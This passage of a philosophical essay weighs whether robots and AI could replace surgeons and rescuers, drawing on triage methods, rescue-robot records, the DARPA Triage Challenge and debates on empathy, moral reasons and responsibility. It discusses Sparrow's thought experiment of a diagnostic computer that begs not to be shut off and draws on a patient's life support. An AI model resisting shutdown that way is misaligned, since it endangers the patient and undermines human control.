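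| Stage | Mechanical tasks | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Entering gaps, listening, pointing cameras | Where to search first; when to call off the search |
| Access | Propping, cutting, lifting | Which route to take; how much danger the crew should accept |
| Treatment | Stopping bleeding, setting up a drip | Whom to treat first; whether to treat before lifting |
| Extraction | Strapping, carrying | When to move the casualty; when to pull the crew out |

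Rescuers have to decide when to lift a slab as well as how to lift it. If a slab has pinned someone's legs for hours, the crushed muscle releases potassium when the pressure comes off, and this can stop the heart. Medics therefore try to give fluids before the crew lifts. A machine could raise the slab to the same height and at the same speed as a trained rescuer, and still kill the casualty by lifting ten minutes too early.

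Rescuers often decide where to search first by the time of day. After a collapse at three in the morning, they head for what is left of the bedrooms. But they may hear one voice on the near side of the building and have good reason to think a family of five is on the far side, where they hear nothing. Going to the voice is more likely to save someone, but going to the family might save more people.

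Each entry also puts the crew at risk. According to a figure that rescue roboticists often cite, 135 rescuers died after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, 65 of them in confined spaces that flooded.

Officials find it hard to call off a search because they can rarely be sure that nobody is left alive. Rescuers find most survivors in the first few days, but in 2013 they found a woman alive in the ruins of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh 17 days after it collapsed. Officials who stop early may abandon someone like her, but if they search every site for weeks, crews will risk their lives mostly to recover the dead. A better sensor would make the decision easier, but officials would still have to decide how small a chance of finding someone justifies the risk.

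### Sorting casualties

DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* defines *triage* as quickly assessing patients to determine who needs medical care first. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research for the American military. Many American ambulance services use a method called START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment", which takes less than a minute for each casualty:

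1. Casualties who can walk go to a separate area and get a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. A casualty who then starts to breathe gets a red tag, for immediate treatment, and one who doesn't gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help.
3. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute gets a red tag.
4. So does anyone without a pulse at the wrist.
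5. So does anyone who can't follow a simple command, such as squeezing the rescuer's hand. Everyone else gets a yellow tag and waits.

The second step differs from ordinary emergency care. An ambulance crew with a single patient in cardiac arrest would start chest compressions, by hand or with a machine. At a bus crash with thirty casualties, even perfect compressions would be a mistake, because the rescuer would be treating someone who will probably die while others bleed to death nearby.

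A machine could do much of START, since most steps compare one observation with a fixed threshold. But somebody has to decide whether casualties outnumber rescuers by enough to justify black tags, and reverse that decision when more ambulances arrive. START also does not rank the people with red tags. A casualty who is bleeding internally may pass every test, get a yellow tag, and collapse twenty minutes later. DARPA argues that current triage methods cannot reliably predict who needs life-saving care first.

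### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein gave the best-known account of how commanders make decisions without such a checklist. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Each officer first told the whole story, and the interviewers then arranged the events on a timeline. For each point where the officer could have acted differently, they asked what the other options were and how the officer had chosen. The researchers looked first for signs that the officer had weighed options or followed a rule, and considered other explanations only if they found none.

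The officers rarely felt they had made a choice. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81 per cent), they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. They compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of the points. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and colleagues call this *recognition-primed* decision making. When a commander recognises a type of fire, the commander draws on memories of similar fires to judge which signs matter, what should happen next and what to do first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action. If it seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If not, the commander changes it or considers the next option. The commander looks for the first plan that will work, without ranking every possible plan.

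One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it straps on from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason. The belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders fastens from behind, so he ordered his crew to use that. All this took less than a minute. The belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a plain rope.

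Failing to recognize a situation can also be useful. In a burning house, another officer had his crew spray water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, but it had little effect. He noticed that the house was very hot and very quiet, could not explain it, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of other house fires. A machine that handled the hose exactly as his crew did would have fallen through the floor unless it could also detect that mismatch.

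The study gives some support to the view that machines could take over such decisions. If commanders mostly match situations to types they have learned from experience, a neural network that learns from examples might work somewhat similarly. But some of what commanders know would be hard to record. At a plastics factory, one officer judged the danger partly by how spongy the roof felt. Klein and colleagues say people learn to recognize that feel only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs.

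The study is weaker evidence about rescuers at a collapsed building. Only two of the 32 incidents were rescues, one from the overpass and one from a wrecked car. The officers described their thoughts from memory, sometimes years later, and nobody formally tested whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided and did not assess whether their decisions were correct.

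A fire at an oil pumping station may be a better guide to how rescuers make decisions at a large collapse. It burned for nearly a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. They conferred, compared options far more often, and eventually called in consultants. Few rescuers have worked at more than a handful of major collapses, so a new one may not resemble any they know. A machine's developers would have the same problem, because rare disasters provide few examples to learn from.

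### Robots at real disasters

Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who has worked at Texas A&M University, has taken robots to disasters since the 2001 World Trade Center attack and has documented how rescuers use them. At the World Trade Center, operators steered small tracked robots into gaps too narrow or hot for people and dogs. They found human remains but no survivors. Even a perfect robot would have had little chance of finding any, since rescuers pulled the last living person from the rubble about 27 hours after the towers fell. The team could not recover one robot after it lost its radio link.

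Robots at later disasters have mostly measured and filmed. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, operators sent American tracked robots into the reactor buildings to measure radiation where a person could not safely stay. Later that year they had to abandon a Japanese robot, Quince, inside one building after its communication cable failed. At the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where 29 men died in 2010, water got into an army robot and it broke down in the entrance tunnel.

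Legged robots and drones have had some success as scouts. When a parking garage in Lower Manhattan partly collapsed in 2023, fire chiefs withdrew their crews because the building was still unstable, and sent in a four-legged robot and drones to film the inside. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a team from Singapore searched rubble with live cockroaches carrying infrared cameras. Engineers could steer the cockroaches with electrical signals, but the insects found no survivors.

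There seems to be no documented case of a robot freeing a living person from a collapsed building by itself. Robots have helped to save people in other settings. In 2018 an Australian lifeguard flew a drone to two teenagers struggling in the surf and dropped them a float, which they used to reach the beach. But the lifeguard made the decisions, as the operators did at nearly all of these disasters. The robots' record is therefore evidence about what their bodies and sensors can do, but provides very little evidence about machine judgement.

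The heavier mechanical tasks remain difficult for robots even in contests. The Fukushima disaster prompted the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which aimed to develop robots dexterous and robust enough for places too dangerous for people. According to Control Design's *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, a South Korean team won the 2015 final and its $2 million prize, and the Florida institute IHMC Robotics came second.

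Eleven years later, IHMC was one of five winners of a US Army competition for humanoid robots. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes how IHMC's robot, Alex, followed spoken commands across a field and then walked through woods under remote control. It dug with a small shovel but failed to get the dirt into a bucket. It finally collapsed, and people had to carry it away on a gurney. The Army was testing for military use, and the team had concentrated on walking and obeying commands, so the digging failure is weak evidence of what a robot built for digging could do. But Alex was still far from being able to clear rubble around a trapped person's chest.

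### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Robots have made more progress at sorting casualties than at freeing them, which requires more strength. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest that ended in November 2026, teams built robots and drones to find casualties and assess their injuries. In the 2025 round, DARPA awarded points on each run for correctly identified parts of each injury and deducted points for wrong answers. DART, led by the research organisation Battelle, won with 728 points, and the University of Maryland's RoboScout scored 630.

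The result depended heavily on the scenario, though the totals don't show it. DART scored 536 points in one run and 192 in the other, where three teams beat it. A team called UAS-DTU scored 109 and then 278. Two runs are too few to separate luck from skill, but a hospital or fire service could not assume that the winner would be the best system for its next disaster.

Some of the software combines several uncertain signs. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) does this with a *Bayesian network*, which calculates the chance of a condition from how common it is and how often each sign appears with and without it. Suppose one casualty in five is bleeding severely, and a camera reports blood on 80 per cent of those casualties and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100 casualties, the camera would flag 16 who are bleeding severely and 8 who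 aren't, so a flagged casualty has a 67 per cent chance of severe bleeding. If fast breathing is present in 70 per cent of severe bleeders and 30 per cent of the others, and is otherwise unrelated to the camera's report, detecting it as well raises the chance to 82 per cent.

A medic must still decide what to do when the calculation gives 82 per cent. The medic might run to this casualty, or first finish with another whose chance is 60 per cent but who is only two steps away. DARPA settles a similar question for its contest by setting the number of points deducted for a false report. At a real disaster, a false report takes up a medic's time, and the harm depends on who else is waiting. The developers of the Bayesian system say they want it to support expert responders, not replace human judgement in critical care.

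For the 2026 final, DARPA tested machines alone on four functions, such as locating casualties and measuring vital signs, and then with medics. RoboScout won the $1.5 million top prize, according to *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), written for the team's own university. Its drones and robot dogs carried cameras, radar and microphones, and sent each casualty's position and condition to the medics' tablets, which showed casualties as coloured pins on a map.

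RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics without robots found about half, according to *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a UA.News article relaying an Ars Technica report. The team also identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but deteriorated from internal bleeding, which a quick START check could easily miss. This is the best evidence so far that machines can improve rescue decisions as well as movements.

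But the result does not show that the robots could replace the medics. People steered the robots for almost 40 per cent of each run, although the robots could work autonomously, so the medics without robots also lacked any help the operators gave. The casualties were actors and manikins with injuries that the organisers had chosen, so the judges always knew the right answer. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme for DARPA, said the teams still had to test their models on data from real trauma patients.

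In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Joshua Gaus, who worked on RoboScout's drones, explains that people readily recognise a casualty who is half-buried or missing a limb, but robots will miss anything they haven't seen in training. The Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot had a similar gap because its makers left abnormal anatomy out of the training data. The gap matters even more after a building collapse, where half-buried casualties are typical.

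A robot-made map could also mislead medics if it leaves out a casualty. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes to survey a simulated 13-vehicle pile-up before the medics went in. The medics could then go straight to the people marked on the map. If the robots had missed someone under a truck, medics following the map might have walked past a person they would have found in an ordinary search. Organisers could test this by secretly deleting a few casualties from the map and counting how many of them the medics still find.

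### When competent people choose differently

The organisers of the Triage Challenge could mark answers right or wrong because they had chosen each actor's injuries. Marking the order of treatment would have been harder, because competent medics may agree about every injury and still disagree about whom to treat first. When they disagree, describing a machine's decisions as "identical to a person's" has no definite meaning unless the person is specified.

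DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, starts from this disagreement. Its researchers try to measure how a particular trusted person makes decisions and to build algorithms that decide the same way. They mostly study triage, but the programme has also supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), a paper on matching people's insurance choices.

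*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios with several possible answers. In one, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital, and the medic must decide how many to delegate to an inexperienced assistant, the only help available. Each scenario tests an attribute on which decision-makers differ, such as risk aversion. The researchers instructed language models to decide like someone high or low in that attribute, and measured how often the models chose the corresponding answer. They also tested the models without this instruction, and tried combining several answers from the same model. The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were small and are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

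*ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing such decision-makers and gives a more troubling example. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without further instructions, the model treats the thief first. When told to give great weight to what people deserve, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

A real medic might make the same choice, so the model could match that medic perfectly and still be wrong. The First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A military medic who delayed treating a prisoner because he thought the prisoner deserved it less would break this rule. Matching a person is therefore not enough unless the person's way of deciding is acceptable.

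Defenders of matched performance could respond that a machine should choose what most rescuers would choose. Suppose a rescue involves ten choices, and on each one 60 per cent of competent rescuers prefer one option and 40 per cent the other. If their preferences are independent, two rescuers picked at random agree on average on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the choices. A machine that always takes the majority option agrees with a random rescuer on 60 per cent. It therefore agrees with rescuers slightly more often than they agree with one another, which seems a fair point in its favour.

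The machine would behave like the average rescuer, but the chance that any given rescuer would make all ten of the same choices is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. This may not matter if the choices are unrelated, but it can if they belong to one plan. Half the team might want to tunnel in from the cellar and half to lift slabs from above. Either plan could work, but a machine that combined steps from both could bring the building down.

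Accepting any choice that some competent rescuer would make is too loose a standard, as it was for surgeons. It would let the machine treat the worst injured first at one disaster and the youngest first at the next, only because some competent rescuer might do either. A rescuer who switched like that would have to explain why.

If we judge a machine by counting survivors, we don't have to choose which human rescuer it should match. This works well when one plan clearly saves more people. It works less well when rescuers hear a voice on one side of the building and a family on the other side is silent. Rescuers who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about whether to give up a likely rescue for the chance of a larger one. Someone has to settle that disagreement before engineers can specify what the machine should do.

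### People who followed a misleading robot

Many developers keep a person in charge to catch the machine's mistakes, but an experiment at Georgia Tech gives reason to doubt that people will catch them in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

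All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost on the way to the meeting room a few minutes earlier. By the formula used earlier for unbroken runs, this result is compatible with up to 11 per cent of people refusing to follow, and up to 21 per cent of those who had just seen the robot get lost.

The team then tried other failures on smaller groups, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it when the alarm sounded. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

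A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment tested the volunteers and not the machine. Most were students in a university building, and some may have guessed the fire was not real. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure in the smoke, but the difference from the simulations could also come from the setting or from the volunteers' trust in the university.

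The team also did not test whether people would follow a human guide in a bright vest who had just got lost on the way to the room, which would be the most useful comparison here. People might well have followed that guide too, and then the result would be about obedience in emergencies rather than about robots. If they would have followed the person less readily, a robot and a person could point in the same direction and have different effects. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of guide, and with people who regularly use the building, could show which explanation is right.

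Rescue commanders have more training than these students and would presumably check more. But a medic following pins on a tablet among screaming people is under more pressure than anyone in that corridor was. A fire service that relies on medics to notice the machine's errors should test whether they do, and the test should include wrong pins as well as missing ones.

### Where a machine should differ from a person

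Robots are useful in a gas-filled basement because they don't breathe, whereas a perfect copy of a rescuer would collapse there. They can also be small enough to enter gaps that no adult could. In smoke and darkness, a thermal camera can show a warm body that a rescuer would not see. The strongest case for rescue robots therefore doesn't depend on line 1 of the argument for replacement, that the machine performs the role's mechanical tasks identically.

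The US Air Force is interested in RoboScout for the same reason. Jody Cantu, who oversees research on transport and care for injured airmen, told Tucker that the robots could go first where chemicals might injure the medics. A light robot may also disturb an unstable pile of concrete less than a person would, and commanders can send it where they wouldn't send a crew. Even a robot that searches much worse than a rescuer can be an adequate substitute when people aren't allowed in.

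However, the robot may leave the commander with a harder decision. If it finds a living person it cannot carry, the commander has to decide whether to send people in after all. If it finds somebody who seems dead, the commander may keep the crew out, and that decision depends on the accuracy of the robot's reading. RoboScout's dogs measure the pulse from slight changes in the colour of the face, which dust could hide, and breathing from the movement of the chest, which a slab could hide. Before trusting such a reading, a commander would need to know how often the robots miss signs of life in people covered in dust and half under concrete.

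## Care, moral reasons and accountability

Suppose engineers solved these problems, so that a surgical robot stopped at an abnormal duct whenever Ames would, advised against surgery for the patients she would send home, and made no more mistakes than she does. Suppose too that a rescue robot found a pulse under the dust as reliably as a medic and left a slab in place when it should. Both lines of the argument for replacement would then be about the same tasks, including judgement. Anyone who still denied that the machine could hold the role would have to name something the role requires besides good movements and good decisions.

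Philosophers have suggested that a surgeon or rescuer must care about the person they are helping, act for moral reasons, or be someone who can answer for what happened.

### A voice under the rubble

In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), William James imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul who laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her companion exactly as a loving woman would. He used the example in a discussion of religion, to correct his earlier claim that "God" and "matter" mean the same thing if both lead us to expect the same future. He thought nobody would accept the sweetheart as the full equivalent of a woman, because people crave sympathy and recognition and value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the feeling behind it.

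His example carries over easily to rescue. A slab has pinned a woman's legs, and the crew needs six hours to reach her. A robot small enough to crawl through the gap brings her water. Through its loudspeaker it explains the noises overhead, asks about her children, and falls silent when she wants quiet. A good rescuer would have said the same things in the same tone. The objection to counting this as equivalent runs as follows:

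1. A rescuer's role includes feeling concern for the casualty.
2. The machine feels nothing.
3. So the machine does not do all that the role requires, however well it behaves.

The first premise could mean that felt concern matters through its effects. A rescuer who cares may notice sooner that the woman has stopped answering, and she may hold on longer if she believes that somebody wants her to live. The premise could also mean that felt concern matters in itself, so that she would lack something even if the machine noticed just as soon and she held on just as long.

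James's reasoning supports the first claim better than the second. He says that people value kindness as a manifestation of a consciousness they believe in, and that belief in the automatic sweetheart would not satisfy them. If the woman under the slab wrongly thinks a person is talking to her by radio, she has that belief and the satisfaction it brings, so James's reasoning gives no ground for saying she has lost anything, at least until she finds out. Many people will still feel that she has been cheated, and they are the ones who hold that concern matters in itself.

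Surgery makes their position look doubtful. An anaesthetised patient can't notice whether the surgeon cares, and a surgeon who thinks about her mortgage while closing the wound has still done the operation. Some detachment may even help. In *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery*, Sullins describes how surgeons have to shift from seeing a fellow person to seeing an unconscious body as a mechanism, and then back. If a surgeon can rightly set aside her feeling for the patient while cutting, the role can hardly require it at that moment. Similarly, someone who has gone numb after three days of pulling out bodies still counts as a rescuer.

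The position seems much stronger if the woman is going to die before anyone can reach her. Nothing said to her will then change the outcome, but she may want somebody to be with her, and she is still alone if the voice comes from a machine that feels nothing. One can accept this and still send the robot, because otherwise she would hear no voice at all. Felt concern could be valuable without being a requirement for the role, just as a hospital may prefer a kind surgeon but still employ one who only does the job correctly.

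Rescuers often don't have to choose between a robot and a person who cares whether the victim lives. The robot can reach her and carry the voice of a medic at the surface. This works only while the robot stays connected, and robots lost their connections at the World Trade Center and at Fukushima.

### What people think of empathy from a machine

If concern matters because of its effects, researchers can measure how well machines imitate it. Machines do this very well in written conversation. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies in which people rated the empathy of replies to patients' questions. In 13 of these studies, raters found the chatbots' replies more empathetic than the human ones. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations. If ratings of both kinds of reply follow bell curves of equal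 width, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours the machines. It covers only text, and a clinician who would hold a patient's hand in person may write just two curt lines when typing between appointments. The raters were often not the patients. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) addressed part of this criticism in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In four experiments with 556 participants, raters found AI replies more compassionate than human ones, including those from trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies were AI-written.

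Those raters were judging replies to somebody else, and the result changes when people receive the replies themselves. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described something emotional in their own lives and received a reply. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The label made the most difference for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Even suspecting that the supposed human had used AI made participants feel less supported.

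This is close to an experimental version of James's automatic sweetheart, and he predicted the result. It is also evidence against the idea that the difference will disappear once the behaviour is good enough, since the wording did not depend on the label. But the studies measured the effect of a belief, and a false belief had the same effect as a true one would, so they don't show that felt concern matters in itself.

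A hospital could get the benefit by lying about who is speaking. That would not be worth it, because a patient who discovered the lie would have reason to doubt everything else the hospital had told her, including the risks of the operation. Rescuers have a further reason to be honest. If the woman under the slab believes a person has crawled in beside her, she may conclude that the way out is open.

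Trust matters to surgery more directly, because a patient who distrusts a machine may refuse an operation that would help her. Stai, Heller and colleagues surveyed 264 members of the public for *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine* (2020). Respondents trusted a diagnosis from a computer about as much as one from a doctor, but the idea of automated surgery made them uncomfortable. Most also wrongly believed that partly autonomous operations of the kind described were already taking place, so their discomfort was based on little knowledge of what robots do.

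Some of the distrust concerns the institutions that use the machine. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 American adults. About 66 per cent had low trust that their health system would use AI responsibly, and 58 per cent had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Greater accuracy alone would not reassure people who doubt that the hospital would tell them about a robot's failures.

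Surveys like these record what people expect, but people may behave differently in a real situation. The volunteers at Georgia Tech followed a robot through smoke minutes after watching it get lost. Patients can miss good treatment if they trust a machine too little or accept bad treatment if they trust it too much, so a hospital should want their trust to match the machine's record.

### A surgeon with the wrong motives

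The second answer comes mostly from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons even if they made moral decisions as well as soldiers do, because they could not act for the right reasons. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whoever makes a decision about life and death ought to make it for the reasons that make it right.
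2. Acting for a reason takes certain attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of the action.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine make the decision, even if it decides correctly.

They support the first step with two examples. One is a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's race but kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. The other is a sociopath who obeys every rule but is not moved by the reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about recruiting either, though neither does anything a good soldier would not do.

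The surgical equivalent might be a surgeon who enjoys cutting people open. Her results are excellent, she operates only when necessary, and her patients don't know that she enjoys it. Few hospitals would be happy to find this out. Part of their worry would be that she may one day operate on someone who doesn't need it. If we somehow knew that her record would last, the remaining objection would be more about her character than about the care her patients received.

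A machine also differs from this surgeon because it takes no pleasure in harm. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* uses this difference to argue for the machines. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a weapon cannot act for the wrong ones, so the weapon is preferable unless we compare it with an ideal soldier. Unlike a robot, surgeons can also be tempted by a fee, a reputation for speed or a wish to go home. But the robot's manufacturer may have bad motives too, and can build them into the product. If the company sets the threshold for recommending surgery a little low because it earns money on each operation, that motive will affect the recommendations of every copy of the robot, though no copy has the motive itself.

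The argument about weapons is much weaker when applied to a hospital. A soldier under attack has not agreed to let anyone decide whether to kill him, and it seems plausible that whoever decides owes him at least serious thought. But a patient who cares more about the injury rate than about anybody's motives can choose the robot and waive any claim she had to a well-motivated surgeon. An unconscious casualty cannot waive such a claim, though a rescuer can be fairly sure that she would rather live.

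Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a strong reason against such machines, but one that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes. Even on their view, a robot that injured half as many patients as a surgeon might be the right choice. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects their argument against deployment as unsound.

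### Is a patient owed a good outcome or a good motive?

People who think a machine can replace a surgeon if it performs equally well argue that the patient is owed a good outcome and that the surgeon's motives are a private matter. This argument has considerable force, because a patient whose surgeon operated well for the money has no grounds to complain about the operation.

But this reply needs correcting, because surgeons don't owe patients a good outcome. Some patients die after faultless surgery, and nobody has wronged them. A good outcome isn't enough either, since a surgeon who operates drunk wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Surgeons seem to owe a patient treatment that depends, at each step, on what is good for her and what she has agreed to. The drunk surgeon's success didn't depend on these things in the right way, but a machine's could. If the robot would have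 stopped if the duct had been abnormal, and would have left the gallbladder alone if the patient had changed her mind, then her interests and choices determined what it did, whether or not it felt anything about them.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that this is enough for moral agency. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is a being physically identical to a person but without experiences. Her moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, betray and threaten just as people do, but without feeling guilt, pity or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because people lose jobs and go to prison as a result of what algorithms recommend. She argues that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, that one responds to a moral reason by caring about it, and that something that has never felt anything cannot care.

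Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for that reason, because it has no idea what hurting is. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping does so because it was instructed to, not because the stranger's arms are strained. Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general acquaintance with pleasure and pain is enough. A surgeon who had never had an operation would therefore meet this requirement, unlike a robot.

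She considers the objection that a machine functionally equivalent to a moral agent is a moral agent, and gives two replies. The first is that such equivalence may never be achieved, because programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, if they programmed it never to make people cry, they would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and it would still go wrong in the first case that needed an exception nobody had written.

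The example is about machines that follow written rules, so the earlier answer to Dreyfus applies here too. But a machine that learns from examples still relies on stand-ins, because a network trained on surgeons' notes would also learn the surgeons' mistakes. In any case, this reply gives a reason to doubt that a machine could ever match human judgement, but it doesn't address what would be missing from one that did.

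Véliz's second reply, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people who design and use them escape blame and grow careless. That is a good reason to keep blaming people, but hardly a reason against letting a machine decide where to put a surgical clip. Véliz does not offer it as one, since she regards algorithms as tools for which human beings must answer. Someone could accept everything she says about moral agency and still let a robot operate, provided that a person remained responsible.

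Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Véliz opposes, accept a "mind-less morality", in which a system can be the source of good and evil without having any experiences. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) agree with Véliz that current AI lacks real agency and autonomy, but their reasons are that its objectives come from outside and that it cannot critically reflect on itself. They do not rule out that later systems will do better. The difference matters to engineers because they could try to build and test a capacity to question one's own objectives, at least in its outward form, while nobody knows how to build something that feels or how to check whether they had succeeded.

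### When losing a machine would be like losing a person

In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow asked when a machine would matter as much as a patient. He imagined a hospital where a fire has cut the power, leaving enough electricity to keep only one of two patients on life support. The senior medical officer has to choose between them. Later, the batteries of the hospital's diagnostic computer begin to fail, and it starts to draw on the supply that keeps the surviving patient alive. The computer converses so well that people on the telephone take it for a human being. Switching it off would destroy it permanently, and it begs the officer not to. No other lives depend on the decision. Sparrow proposed that machines will have become persons when choosing between the computer and the patient is as hard as choosing between the two patients.

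On one influential view, a person is anything with certain capacities, such as feeling pleasure and pain, reasoning, and having plans and a sense of its own past and future. A machine with those capacities would pass the test. Engineers could presumably keep improving it, and before long the officer would be obliged to save the machine and let the patient die. Sparrow finds this so hard to believe that he takes it as evidence against the view.

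Sparrow prefers an account on which our idea of a person is closely tied to remorse, grief and sympathy. The officer who let the first patient die might see that patient's face in her dreams for years, and we would understand. Sparrow thinks we could not take seriously someone who was haunted like this by a machine, because we can always doubt whether a machine feels what it seems to feel. Suppose a machine looks like a filing cabinet covered in lights, and an engineer explains which pattern means pain and which means joy, then comes back to say she had been reading the wrong manual. After that, we could not tell from the lights what the machine feels, or whether it feels anything. Sparrow believes the same doubt would arise about a lifelike android as soon as we learned that somebody had designed it.

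His example shows that we might not know, which is a weaker claim than that there is nothing to know. The emphasis on expressive faces and bodies is also a problem, because some paralysed patients cannot move at all, and nobody thinks switching off their ventilators would be less terrible. Sparrow could answer that they are human beings, whose inner lives we do not normally doubt. But that answer relies heavily on their species, and those who define persons by their capacities call such reliance prejudice.

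Failing the test is an advantage in a rescue robot. A commander who loses a tracked robot in a flooded basement loses equipment and perhaps a chance of finding someone, but the robot leaves no grieving family. That alone can make the robot the better choice. Sparrow suggests in a footnote that individuality may also matter, since some future artificial beings might count as individuals with histories of their own, while others would be replaceable units. A rescue robot whose software also runs on ten other robots seems much closer to a replaceable unit.

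According to the two earlier objections, only a machine with feelings could comfort the woman under the slab or act for moral reasons. But such a machine could also suffer down there beside her. If engineers ever built one, the commander would have to weigh its life against the woman's, and would lose her best reason for sending a robot. It is therefore inconsistent to object that a robot feels nothing while relying on that fact to justify putting it in danger.

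### The responsibility gap

Machines that match competent surgeons will sometimes injure patients, since competent surgeons do. Suppose a robot removes the gallbladder of a patient, Clarke, while a surgeon, Dunn, supervises. The robot misidentifies Clarke's common bile duct as the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it. Dunn is watching the same image and sees nothing wrong. Four days later Clarke turns yellow, and she needs a major operation to join her liver to her bowel.

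Andreas Matthias gave the name *responsibility gap* in 2004 to a problem with machines that learn. Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons three years later. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, summarises Sparrow's claim: if such a weapon committed a war crime, nobody could reasonably bear the blame. Applied to Clarke, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an injury only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it.
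2. The robot worked out from examples how to recognise a duct, so neither its makers nor the hospital nor Dunn could have foreseen or prevented this particular cut.
3. It makes no sense to blame the robot.
4. So it is not fair to blame anyone.

The third step is disputed. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A surgical robot could do something similar if a complaint about one injury changed how it behaved in the next operation. Blame would then serve one of its usual purposes, which is to correct behaviour. But Clarke would still have nobody to be angry with. Véliz points out that locking up a robot would only be for show, because confinement is a punishment only for someone who values freedom.

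The second step is the weakest. Even though the makers could not foresee this particular cut, they could foresee that the robot would cut the wrong duct in some patients, and they should have known from their trials roughly how often. People are regularly to blame for taking risks whose exact result they could not predict, as when a driver speeds through a village and hits a child. Schieman argues similarly that our existing moral ideas are enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone in war.

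In Clarke's case, several people made choices that affected her risk:

| Who | What they controlled | What could make them blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, tests, warnings | Leaving out abnormal anatomy, or concealing failures |
| Hospital | Purchase, choice of patients, staffing | Using the robot on patients unlike those in its trials |
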